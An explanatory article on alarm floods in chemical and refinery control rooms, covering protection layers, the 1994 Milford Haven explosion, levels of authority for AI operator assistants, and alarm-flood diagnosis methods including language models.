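# How an AI assistant should behave during a plant upset or alarm flood

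## Alarms, operators and assistants in a plant control room

Chemical plants, oil refineries and power stations run day and night, and a handful of operators watch over each one from a control room. They work at consoles, which are banks of screens that display temperatures, pressures, flows and levels from thousands of instruments. From the console, an operator can open a valve, start a pump or change an automatic controller's target value. For most of a shift, the automatic controls need little intervention. A plant upset, or abnormal situation, is a disturbance that these controls cannot correct by themselves, so operators must step in.

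A bad plant upset can set off hundreds of alarms in a few minutes. *Alarm Floods and Their Connection to Plant Incidents* (Beebe, Ferrer and Logerot, 2012) notes that investigators of many catastrophic accidents found that such alarm floods had distracted the operators just beforehand. Companies now sell AI assistants that read plant data and advise control room operators or make limited changes themselves. Whether an assistant's message helps depends a good deal on when it arrives and what else is already protecting the plant.

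### The layers of protection

Engineers arrange a plant's protection in layers, so that each layer acts only when the ones before it have failed to keep the process under control. A tank with a rising liquid level can illustrate all of them.

In a control loop, a sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and opens or closes the outlet valve to shrink the difference. A large plant has hundreds of these loops or more. They run on a distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers behind the operator's screens. A loop continually corrects small disturbances, but it fails when the sensor misreads, the valve sticks, or the disturbance is too big for a fully open valve to correct.

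Advanced control sits above the loops. It is software that uses a mathematical model of the process to move many set points together, usually to keep a unit at its most profitable operating point without breaking any limits. It is only loosely a protective layer, because that point often lies close to a limit. *Managing Human Reliability*, by Bullemer and Reising, reports that a Honeywell team visited five plants in 1993 and 1994 and found that upsets tended to arise where a plant ran close to its original design limits. Several operators also told the team how hard it was to stay in practice at controlling the process while advanced control was running it for them.

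If the level still climbs past an alarm limit, the console sounds a tone and flashes a message. The alarm itself changes nothing in the plant. It protects only through the next layer, the operator, who has to notice it, work out the cause and act. The safety consultancy exida distinguishes operator response from relief valves, dikes and safety instrumented systems because of the human factor. An engineer can test a relief valve on a bench, but an operator's chance of responding correctly depends on what else is happening in the control room, which is usually a lot during an upset.

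If the level reaches a higher limit, the safety instrumented system closes the inlet valve or stops the feed pump without operator action. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. The system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the DCS does not also disable the protection.

The last layer in the sequence is mechanical. When pressure in a vessel exceeds a set value, a relief valve opens and releases the contents into a network of pipes that leads to the flare, a tall stack where the plant burns off excess gas. On the way, a knock-out drum separates liquid from the gas, because flare pipework designed for gas may fail if a slug of liquid enters it.

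The gap between the alarm and the trip is the operator's working time. In ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a training presentation from the automation supplier, a simple diagram divides that gap into the operator's response and the time the process itself takes to react. A rough estimate of the whole gap is the time-to-limit:

time-to-limit = (trip limit − present value) ÷ present rate of change

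Suppose a tank's alarm sounds at 80 per cent full, its trip is set at 92 per cent and the level is rising by one percentage point a minute. The operator has twelve minutes before the trip. If the tank takes four minutes to respond after the operator moves the right valve, that leaves eight minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act, or less if the level starts rising faster. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes the principle that operators should have enough time to carry out a defined response before the condition escalates.

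An AI assistant that gives advice does so within those eight minutes. The advice can shorten the diagnosis, but it can also take up some of the time because the operator has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

### What counts as an alarm

The main standard on the subject is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and revised in 2016. According to ISA, the committee based the revision on IEC 62682, an international version published in 2014. Both standards define an alarm as a sound or visual signal that tells the operator about faulty equipment, a process that has strayed from its normal range, or another abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

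exida's *Alarm Management* explains what each phrase of the definition excludes. A limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm, because nobody sees or hears it. Neither is a notice meant for a maintenance technician or a manager. A normal event such as a pump stopping on schedule is not an alarm either, although a pump that has stopped when it should be running qualifies. The qualification at the end matters most, because it means there should be no alarm if the operator has nothing to do. EEMUA 191, an older and widely used British guide, leaves those last words out of its definition, at least in the wording ABB quotes. The guide is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

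Every alarm has a priority, which the standards define by how serious the consequences would be and how much time the operator has to prevent them. A slow leak of something toxic and a fast rise in something harmless may therefore get the same priority. Guidance recommends that about 80 per cent of alarms be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. ABB's version adds a top tier of under 1 per cent. High-priority alarms are kept scarce because if half the alarms in a list had the highest priority, it would no longer help operators choose what to look at first.

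When an alarm arrives, the operator acknowledges it by pressing a button or touching the line on the screen. The sound stops and the flashing light turns steady, then stays on until the condition has cleared. Under pressure, an operator may acknowledge an alarm without understanding it. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes operators who acknowledge alarms without looking at them. An assistant that took acknowledgement as a sign of understanding would therefore be wrong when the operator is under pressure and the mistake matters most.

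To answer an alarm, an operator has to detect it, investigate the conditions behind it, decide on an action, take that action, and watch the process to confirm that it worked, according to Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*. Hollifield, a consultant and member of the ISA alarm committee, estimates that an operator can handle one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, without neglecting other duties. Two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage over long periods. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains the first figure: an operator needs ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the measurement start to recover. Its targets, drawn from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, apply to large plants with a central control room.

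| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, steady running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (still standing after about a day) | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre defines a flood as starting when the rate passes ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when it drops below five. Other accounts, such as Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents*, start the count at exactly ten, which makes no practical difference. The lower threshold for the end of a flood prevents a rate wavering between nine and eleven from starting and stopping a "flood" every few minutes.

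These numbers are conventions agreed on by committees, not measured limits of human performance. ISA concedes that not everyone accepts them and that they depend on the type of process. Hollifield says more firmly that what an operator can handle depends on which alarms they are. An alarm that calls for "Restart the pump, or start the spare" takes a minute or two, and an operator can get through several of these in ten minutes. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets takes longer to diagnose. If each of the six flows may be either right or wrong, there are 63 combinations with at least one wrong flow, and the operator has to compare trends to find out which one is causing the alarm. Hollifield thinks a person might handle only a few alarms like that in an hour. An operator can cope with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short while if they are all simple.

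### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

One fault can set off many alarms, partly because the vessels in a plant feed one another. When a pump stops, the flow it supplied falls, the next vessel's level drops, a heater with too little liquid passing through it runs hot, and pressures shift upstream and downstream. Each of these changes is real and may cross an alarm limit. The alarms appear in the order in which the effects reach the instruments, which may not be the order that would help an operator find the cause.

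The way engineers build alarm systems multiplies the effect. Until the 1970s an alarm was a lamp on a panel. It took up space and cost money, so somebody had to justify it. On a modern DCS an engineer adds an alarm by ticking a box, and Hollifield counts about a dozen alarm types available for a single temperature sensor. OE Digital reports an offshore platform whose control system had over 10,000 alarms on more than 5,000 points. One pump failure can then trigger "low", "very low" and "falling too fast" alarms on the same flow, and a second set from the instrument next to it.

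Changes of state make alarm floods worse because engineers generally choose alarm limits for a running unit. When the unit trips, its flows, pressures and temperatures fall, as they should, and each may break a limit that no longer applies. Beebe and colleagues, who work for a firm that sells alarm management, hold that floods occur most often when the process changes state. The usual remedy is to switch alarm settings to match the state of the equipment and temporarily hide the alarms expected after a trip. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin by NIH's facilities engineers for their own plants, describes both techniques.

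Some alarms are noise. A chattering alarm, for example, switches on and off as a measurement hovers around its limit. In 15 improvement projects at power plants, Hollifield's company found that chattering alarms made up 52 per cent of the alarms operators received. A few badly configured alarms commonly produce most of the load, and fixing them is cheap. ABB reports that, after a thorough review, a gas plant in Egypt went from 400 alarms in ten minutes to 8 and from 25 shutdowns a year to 6. ABB sells such reviews, so this is presumably one of its better cases, but nobody in the field seems to doubt that routine alarm maintenance works.

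Cleaning up the alarm system works least well on floods. Hollifield acknowledges that equipment trips may still cause them afterwards, and Beebe and colleagues argue that a one-off review lowers the average alarm rate but leaves the operator without help when it is most needed. A low average can hide floods, as in Hollifield's illustrative week, which averages 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 every ten minutes, but includes one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30. If an operator can attend to at most ten alarms every ten minutes, 78 went unattended in the first flood and 104 in the second, 182 in total. About a quarter of the week's alarms came in those 70 minutes.

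During an alarm flood, operators mostly stop using the alarm system. *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from the oil and gas human-performance group HPOG, reports that at as few as ten alarms a minute, operators quickly abandon the alarm list to reduce stress. At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where a major accident happened in 1998, operators ordinarily received three or four hundred alarms a day. Investigators looking into one incident there counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute, according to an account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The operators could only ignore most of these alarms, and nobody could be sure they were ignoring the right ones.

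### Abnormal situation management

The field that studies all this, abnormal situation management, grew out of complaints about alarms. Honeywell, which makes control systems, had brought together a task force of its customers to discuss alarm overload. Some of the members said that alarms were only the visible part of a larger problem: control systems performed well in steady running, and once the process left that state, people struggled to detect what was wrong, understand it and act in time. On 23 October 1989 explosions and fires at a polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and injured 314. According to Williams (2014), in *Improve safety and performance*, the accident pushed the group, which was already meeting, to look at the causes of incidents more broadly, and the members coined the term "abnormal situations" for what they were looking at. (The dates do not quite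 agree. Abnormal Situation Management Consortium's *Managing Human Reliability* (2019) also puts the task force in 1989, while Bullemer and Reising have it forming in 1992.)

The plant visits of 1993 and 1994 came next, followed by a research consortium. Honeywell and seven petrochemical companies contributed $8.5 million, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology nearly matched that amount. Since the late 1990s the members have paid for the work themselves.

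The visiting team found that upsets occurred almost daily in most large plants. Staff dealt with nearly all of them with little loss, and a very small fraction ended in damage, releases or injury. In the plants' own incident reports, people and their working conditions accounted for 42 per cent of the causes on average, equipment for 36 per cent and the process itself for 22 per cent. The team suspected that the figure for people was too low, since staff were reluctant to name a colleague as the cause.

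Two of its other findings bear directly on assistants. Interviewees said that operators sometimes made an upset worse by misreading the situation, responding too slowly, choosing the wrong remedy or typing in the wrong value. Some upsets also needed an extremely quick response, while others needed small, patient moves with time between them for each change to work its way through the plant. Advice to "act now" is therefore not safe by default.

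The industry had usually answered such problems with more automation. Bullemer and Reising point to what researchers call the paradox of automation, in which each addition makes the process more sophisticated and harder for people to understand, so people become less reliable when they are needed. An AI assistant is another such addition. It may be an exception, because part of its job is to explain the plant, but that has to be demonstrated.

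The consortium's estimates of the cost deserve some caution. Its founding proposal put the economic impact at $20 billion or more a year in the petrochemical industry alone, while Williams elsewhere gives $10 billion for the United States, based on 1992 data. The two figures may cover different things, and both come from an organisation that was making the case for its own work.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

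HSE cites the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, as an example of what a poorly designed alarm system can contribute to. Staff there faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* is a short official summary of the accident. The full investigation report, which HSE published in 1997, gives the times.

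A severe electrical storm crossed the site on a Sunday morning. Before 09:00, lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, the first stage of the refinery, and the storm disturbed several other units. Staff shut down every process unit that morning except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

One of the cracker's columns was a debutaniser, which separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. The valve on its liquid outlet had failed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and once the column was full, it could leave only through the relief valves and into the flare line.

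At 10:08 the cracker's wet gas compressor tripped. The plant needs this compressor to recover the useful part of the gas that comes off the cracker. The operators spent much of the next few hours trying to get it running again, and restarted it at 12:28. At 12:46 the debutaniser began venting to the flare for the third time that day. The compressor tripped again at 13:22.

By then the flare's knock-out drum held far more liquid than it could discharge. An automatic pump had once sent liquid from the drum quickly to storage tanks. Years earlier, to save hydrocarbons, the site had replaced that system with a slow recycle back into the cracker, without assessing the possible consequences. Liquid carried over into the drum's outlet pipe, which was built for gas and had corroded inside. The pipe broke at an elbow. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres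 away and exploded, 36 minutes after the third venting had begun. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, records 26 injuries, no deaths and a cost of $154 million, and attributes the absence of deaths to very few people being on site on a Sunday afternoon. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to the key findings of the 1997 report, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. That is one every 2.4 seconds. Split evenly, it is about 125 per operator in ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Marsh describes the alarms as too many and poorly prioritised, and HSE found that the control panel graphics lacked the process overviews the operators needed. Operators could look at individual parts of the cracker, but no single display showed that liquid was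 entering a column and not leaving it.

With the outcome known, several moments stand out at which a message might have changed things.

The earliest useful message would have come when the debutaniser started to fill. It would have said that liquid was entering the column but little or none was reaching the next vessel, even though the outlet valve was shown as open, so the valve indication was probably wrong. One of Marsh's lessons is that control room graphics should include mass balance data, which would have supported this inference. An assistant that took the valve signal at face value would have repeated the control system's error and stated it more confidently.

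The next opportunity to help came in the two hours and twenty minutes between the compressor's first trip and its restart. The operators had good reason to concentrate on the compressor. A reminder before the restart that the debutaniser problem was still unexplained would have pointed them to the debutaniser instead.

The column vented to the flare for a third time at 12:46. A column that vents once may be settling down after a shock, but one that vents for a third time, hours into an upset, is not recovering. HSE lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down among the failures, and at 12:46 there was still more than half an hour to shut it down.

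The last eleven minutes are the hardest case because any message would have competed with 275 others. Operators would probably not have read an accurate account of the debutaniser's mass balance. Only a very short message about stopping the feed or getting people away from the flare drum had much chance of being useful.

No assistant could have repaired the corroded pipe or restored the old pump-out. The moments are also much easier to pick out in an investigation report than at the console, where the valve looked open and every screen showed something urgent. Still, a computer could have used plant data to work out most of what the operators didn't know, provided the right instruments were in place and reading correctly.

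### What an assistant may do

Assistants differ in how much they may do unasked, and the level of authority determines which mistakes are open to them.

At the lowest level, the assistant answers operators' questions, such as why the column pressure is rising or where the procedure for a compressor restart is. The operator controls the timing, so the assistant cannot interrupt, but it can still give an answer that is wrong or too long. It also helps only operators who know what to ask. At Milford Haven, the operators' screen gave them no particular reason to ask about the outlet valve.

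An assistant at the second level watches the plant data continuously and, without being asked, puts a message on the console when it judges that the operator should know something. It could have raised the mismatch at the debutaniser. It could also have sent forty accurate messages that morning about the storm, the fire and the compressor, with the one about the debutaniser somewhere in the middle. These messages are in practice alarms, even if the vendor calls them something else, so it makes sense to apply the ISA-18.2 test, which asks whether the operator has something to do and a reason to do it soon.

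At the third level, the assistant may change settings itself, within limits the plant has fixed in advance. It might move a set point by a few per cent or put a controller into manual. It is then part of the control system as well as an adviser to the operator, so it can cause an upset or make one worse. When diagnosing a problem, the operator must also work out whether the process changed by itself or the assistant changed it.

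At any of these levels, an assistant facing an upset has four choices.

Speaking means showing the operator a message immediately. It would have been right for the debutaniser mismatch in the morning, because the operators did not have the information and had hours in which they could have acted on it.

Staying silent means withholding a message that would not help. When the compressor tripped at 10:08, a flurry of low-flow and low-pressure alarms from the machinery around it would have been expected. Explaining each one would have distracted the operators and given them nothing to act on. Restraint also applies to actions. At the third level, it includes leaving a set point alone when the plant is likely to recover from the disturbance on its own.

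An assistant defers when it leaves a decision to the operator, a written procedure or the automatic protection because they are better placed to make it. It can still raise concerns. Before the 12:28 restart, an assistant could have pointed out that the debutaniser's behaviour was still unexplained and then left the decision about the compressor to the operators and the restart procedure. An assistant at the third level would also defer by not acting on a unit while the safety instrumented system was shutting it down.

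Escalating means bringing in someone with more authority or resources, or pressing for a shutdown. At Milford Haven, the clearest case for escalating was the third venting. The two operators at the console were fully occupied, and stopping the last running unit on a large site was a serious decision to make alone. A message to a shift manager at 12:46 would have reached someone who was not busy acknowledging alarms.

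## Working out what is wrong from a flood of alarms

An assistant needs some idea of what has gone wrong to make any of these choices well. It works from a list of alarms, each with a time, a tag (the code name of an instrument or machine), a type such as "high" or "low", and a priority. Engineers remove many of the uninformative alarms when they configure the alarm system, but someone or something still has to find the fault that explains the rest during the upset. Researchers have tried to do this by matching the alarms against past floods, tracing causes through the plant and, more recently, using language models.

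### Thinning the list in advance

In rationalisation, a team reviews candidate alarms and decides which ones are justified. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019) describes the ISA-18.2 version, in which the team judges each candidate against principles in a document called the alarm philosophy, specifies its design, and records the reasons along with guidance for the operator. According to NIH's facilities engineers, teams most often use a grid that plots the severity of the consequences against the time available to respond.

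If the record for a low-flow alarm lists the usual causes and the first thing to try, the assistant can fetch it in a second without diagnosing anything. A team can remove too many alarms, however. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* warns against simply deleting diagnostic alarms, such as one for a sudden loss of signal from a cooling-flow instrument, because many of them point to the root cause of a wider upset.

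Deadbands and delays deal with chattering alarms. With a deadband of two points, an alarm that sounds at 80 per cent clears only below 78, so a level wavering between 79 and 81 sets it off once. An on-delay holds the alarm back until the measurement has stayed past its limit for a set time. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) counts both as basic alarm design because they need no further logic. A delay does leave the operator less time to respond. Thirty seconds hardly matters for a tank that takes twelve minutes to go from alarm to trip, but it would take most of the time available for a pressure that does so in forty seconds.

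Shelving lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm by hand for a limited period, for example while a technician repairs the sensor. Suppression by plant state automatically hides the alarms expected after a trip. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) places most such methods among the enhanced techniques, which need additional logic or modelling. That logic can wrongly hide alarms that the operators need, for example if a faulty signal shows a running compressor as tripped.

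This sort of work can greatly shorten the list. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) credits the reduction to Emerson's own software, so the figure comes from the supplier. It also measures only the number of alarms, not how quickly operators find faults. Hu, Wang and Chen (2015) point out in *Fast Sequence Alignment for Comparing Industrial Alarm Floods* that floods caused by faults remain difficult to manage.

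### Matching a flood against past ones

A plant with years of alarm logs has probably had some of its faults before. In *Fault isolation by comparing alarm lists using a symbolic sequence matching algorithm*, Charbonnier, Bouchair and Gayet (2014) compared alarm floods using a method that biologists use on genes. They wrote each flood as a string of letters, one letter per alarm, in order of arrival. An algorithm then looks for the highest-scoring alignment of two strings, inserting gaps where one has an alarm that the other lacks. A match scores 1, a mismatch −1 and a gap 0, and the total is divided by the length of the aligned strings.

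With those scores, two gaps always beat a mismatch, so the best alignment contains no mismatches. If the two floods have n₁ and n₂ alarms, and m of them match in order, the formula reduces to:

similarity = m ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − m)

A hypothetical plant has five alarms: low feed flow (F), low drum level (L), high temperature (T), high pressure (P) and an analyser fault (X). Its library holds two past floods. When the feed pump failed, the alarms came in the order F L T P. When the cooling water failed, the order was T P F L. A new flood then arrives in the order F L X T P.

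Four alarms match the pump failure in order and X has no match, so the similarity is 4 ÷ (5 + 4 − 4) = 0.80. Only two alarms can match the cooling failure in order, either F L or T P, so the similarity is 2 ÷ (5 + 4 − 2) = 0.29. The pump failure is the better match. Both stored floods contain the same four alarms, so a method that ignored their order would score them equally.

An operator would want the answer before the flood is over, though, and the scores look much less decisive while the alarms are still coming in:

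| Alarms so far | Similarity to feed pump failure | Similarity to cooling water failure |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F L | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F L X | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F L X T | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| F L X T P | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The first three alarms fit both faults, and the fourth is the first to distinguish them. An assistant that named a cause after the second alarm would have been guessing, however confidently it worded the message.

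Charbonnier and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of a gas system at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, running 13 faults six times each under different conditions. For each fault they built a template from the alarms that recurred in the same order. When they set the similarity threshold so that the right fault appeared on the operator's list in 72 of the 78 tests, the list usually contained about one fault. For three faults in neighbouring flow controllers it contained three, because those faults set off the same alarms in nearly the same order. A comparison that ignored order confused six other faults that the alignment told apart.

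The order of alarms is not always a reliable clue, because the same fault can set them off in a different sequence on another day, and irrelevant alarms get mixed in. Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, report that Charbonnier's group later ignored order, weighted each alarm by how characteristic it was of a fault, and got better accuracy than other methods. But this approach can't easily distinguish floods that have the same alarms with different timing.

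Hu and colleagues compare floods by the order of their alarms, but apply only a small penalty when alarms that arrive almost together swap places. They also give important alarms more weight, so a match scores 3 points at low priority, 4.5 at high and 6 at emergency. Their data contained 699 floods from a working chemical plant, averaging about 90 alarms each. Checking their longest test flood, which had 2,272 alarms, against this library took 63 seconds, compared with more than two hours for an earlier method. They measured speed and the number of matching alarms, but did not establish whether the matched floods had the same cause, which an operator would need to know.

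Parvez (2023), in *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Alarm Flood Monitoring and Analysis*, used refinery data to match a new alarm flood to earlier ones while it was still under way. In one case, the software started with 11 candidate floods and updated their ranking as eight alarms came in over the next nine minutes. These early updates are useful, provided the display also shows how uncertain the early rankings are.

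### Tracing the cause through the plant

Another approach, which needs no library, treats the plant as a map in which every pipe and control signal is an arrow. The software marks the equipment in alarm, then traces the arrows backwards until it finds a point from which the arrows lead to all the marked items.

The earliest alarm is not a reliable guide to the cause. Manca and Fay explain that the critical alarm may not come first because alarm limits are partly arbitrary. For example, a downstream temperature with a tight limit can set off its alarm before the upstream flow that disturbed it does, if the flow has a loose limit.

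Plant drawings go out of date, so researchers have also tried to infer the arrows from data. Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one measurement's past values improve the prediction of another, compared with using only the other's own past values. Transfer entropy follows the same idea, and *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening* (2019) defines it as the information that a source and a target signal share after conditioning on the target's past. Other methods need only the alarm log. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) starts from alarm sequences grouped by fault, and *LMT* (2026) uses the text of alarm records to learn which sections tend to alarm before others. In its simulated process, trouble spread from the feed through the reactor and the column to the recovery section and safety interlocks.

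All of these methods rely on timing, which can mislead. If lightning knocks out a pump and, a second later, a compressor, the log makes it look as though the pump failure stopped the compressor. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a survey, notes that knowledge of how information and energy flow through a plant can help remove such spurious links. Recycle lines and automatic controllers also carry a disturbance back towards its source, so following the arrows upstream may lead in a circle.

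### What a language model adds

These methods produce a name, a ranked list or a score. A language model can combine this output with written material such as procedures, shift logs and rationalisation records, and explain the result in sentences. The surrounding software typically gives the model the alarm list, recent trends, the relevant part of the plant map and retrieved documents. The model returns a summary, a probable cause and something to check.

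*Meet the Ovation™ Alarm Insight Agent*, a 2026 Emerson product sheet, describes a commercial agent that reads the alarm stream of the company's Ovation control system. The agent adds process context, related alarms and each item's place in the equipment hierarchy. For each alarm, it explains what is happening, why it matters and what to check first. In a flood, it produces one summary that highlights the "primary drivers". The model runs on computers at the plant. The sheet gives no figures for how often the agent is right.

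Honeywell released its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026 after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies. The company says the system predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average, according to *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026). That would be a large gain for an operator who has twelve minutes between alarm and trip, but its size depends on how many incidents the system missed and how many of its warnings were false. Payne reports neither number.

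In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, which can also make decisions itself. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The "potential" for better efficiency and reliability mentioned in the announcement is a forecast, not a result.

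A similar prototype for power grids is SEA-IT, an alarm tool from the eGridGPT project at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents no test results but describes three obstacles. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training, utilities will not use the cloud, and the extreme events the tool is meant for may be unlike anything in its training data.

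The claims for these products come from their makers. Independent researchers have studied the more basic question of whether a language model should make the diagnosis or only explain one, using general-purpose models and simulated faults.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, numerical summaries of 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as the field's standard benchmark. For each run, the models had to decide whether the plant was running normally or had one of five faults. On their own, they were right 64.7 per cent of the time on average, while a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, was right 83.3 per cent of the time. When the models also saw the classifier's answer, their average rose to 77.4 per cent, which was still lower than if they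 had copied that answer every time.

The models failed mostly by ignoring correct advice from the classifier. In the 295 cases where the classifier was right and the unaided model was wrong, the models kept to a wrong answer 140 times. In the 99 cases where the unaided model was right and the classifier was wrong, they gave up a correct answer only 15 times. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them but also dropped three-quarters of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Telling the models to weigh both sources fairly led them to give up fewer correct answers but keep more wrong ones, with no overall gain.

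The set-up may explain some of this. The prompt described the classifier's answer as a prior and not as physical evidence, which probably encouraged the models to discount it, and Kim deliberately chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to study. Still, at least one of the two sources was right in 92.8 per cent of cases. When they disagree, an assistant should probably show the operator both candidates and a check that tells them apart, instead of merging them into one confident answer.

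*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a system in which conventional detectors, rather than a language model, decide whether an odd reading comes from a real change in the process, a faulty instrument or corruption of the data on its way to the screen. If the detectors cannot determine the cause, they return "undetermined". The language model receives the decision, the evidence and a list of permitted checks, and writes two or three sentences. Software then tests the text against six rules. The text must name the decided cause and no other, use only numbers that occur in the evidence, recommend a check that suits the cause, and stay within limits on format and length. If it breaks any rule, the operator sees a fixed template instead.

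On 260 simulated incidents, the detectors were right 90 per cent of the time. Four small models that run on a single graphics card named the correct cause in 47 to 59 per cent of incidents when given the same evidence, and in 5 to 41 per cent when given the raw readings. Larger current models might well do better, though Kim's results suggest that a newer model does not necessarily beat a simple detector. The small models did well at writing explanations. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed the rules, and Klymenko judged 46 of a sample of 50 faithful to the evidence. The smallest model typically answered in a quarter of a second and the largest of the four in about 15 seconds, which is a long time when alarms arrive every few seconds.

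Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues propose a similar division of work for operators at CERN in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025). A separate classifier labels each incident as information, warning or critical, and the language model words its advice to match the label but cannot change it.

The drawback of this division is that explanations can repeat the detectors' mistakes. The detectors were wrong in 26 of Klymenko's incidents, and every accepted explanation supported the wrong decision. Operators may find a wrong verdict harder to doubt when it comes as a readable explanation instead of a terse output.

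### How the diagnosis goes wrong

Some floods are unlike anything in the library. A matching program can always find the nearest stored flood, however different it is. With only the cooling failure in its library, the toy program above would have returned "cooling water failure, similarity 0.29", and a language model could have turned that into a convincing paragraph. Manca and Fay treat recognizing unfamiliar floods as a separate requirement, and their method includes a stage that estimates whether a flood belongs to any known class. They tested it on 310 simulated floods in 14 classes, withholding each class from training in turn. They used simulated data partly because companies are reluctant to share real records and nobody can safely cause faults in a working plant. *Addressing Uncertainty in Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Conformal Prediction* (Manca, Kunze and Fay, 2024) applies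 a statistical technique that can return several candidates when the evidence does not support a single one. Telling operators that no past flood matches is useful because it stops them from applying a remedy they remember from an earlier flood.

A language model can in principle use the plant's design to reason about a fault that has no precedent. Kim's experiment cannot show how well models do this, because the models it tested chose from a fixed list.

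A false instrument reading does a different kind of damage, because every later step may repeat it. A summary that takes its facts from the control system will report a valve as open if the control system shows it as open, as it did at Milford Haven. Klymenko's models were poor at spotting such problems for themselves. Two of the four, given only the readings, blamed the instrument in nearly every incident, which is no more informative than never blaming it. The detectors did much better, catching 80 of 100 instrument faults and all 100 cases of corrupted data, but they looked at one measurement at a time. Neighbouring measurements offer another test, because material has to go somewhere:

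rate of change of contents = flow in − flow out

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulate an acetone plant where a drum at the top of the distillation column collects condensed liquid. In normal running, 80.0 kilomoles (a chemist's unit of quantity) return from the drum to the column each hour and 73.2 leave as product, so 153.2 must flow in to keep the drum's level steady.

Suppose the product valve sticks shut while its position signal and the flow meter beside it still read normal. The metered inflow and outflow balance, but the drum is gaining 73.2 kilomoles an hour, or 12.2 in ten minutes, and its level is rising. The unexplained gain equals the metered product flow, which points to the product line. A leak would instead make the drum lose more than the meters account for.

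The balance proves only that at least one reading is wrong. A drifting level sensor could also produce a gap, although that gap would match the product flow only by coincidence. Checking whether the next tank is still filling would settle the matter. Meter error limits what the method can detect. An error of 2 per cent on the inflow is about 3 kilomoles an hour, enough to hide a small leak but not a shut valve. Plants may also have no meter on the condensate and have to estimate its flow from the cooling duty. Ordinary software can do this arithmetic continuously and pass the result to the language model, so that the summary reads "the valve shows open, but the drum is filling as if it were shut".

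A summary can also leave out the one alarm that matters. Methods that learn from past floods discard alarms that seldom occur in them. According to Manca and Fay, one of Charbonnier's methods counts an alarm as irrelevant if it appears in fewer than half of the floods from a given fault. That is sensible for identifying the fault, but an alarm may be rare because it occurs only when the fault becomes dangerous. A language model asked to condense 300 alarms into four lines may similarly tend to report what is typical.

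A fixed rule outside the model can guard against this by listing every high-priority alarm in full beside the summary. If 5 per cent of those 300 alarms were high priority, as the guidance recommends, the list would have 15 lines, which an operator can scan. The rule depends on how well the alarms were prioritised during rationalisation years earlier.

Suppressing an alarm removes a signal that operators rely on and that the plant's engineers decided they must act on, so it needs the engineers' approval and a record. If an assistant wrongly leaves an alarm out of its summary, the alarm is still in the alarm list, and operators who still check the list are no worse off than without the assistant. Emerson takes this safer approach by leaving the existing alarm display unchanged. But once operators get used to reading only the summary during a flood, an alarm missing from it is hidden in practice,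 without anyone having approved that. Plants should therefore probably review what a summary may omit as strictly as they review suppression.

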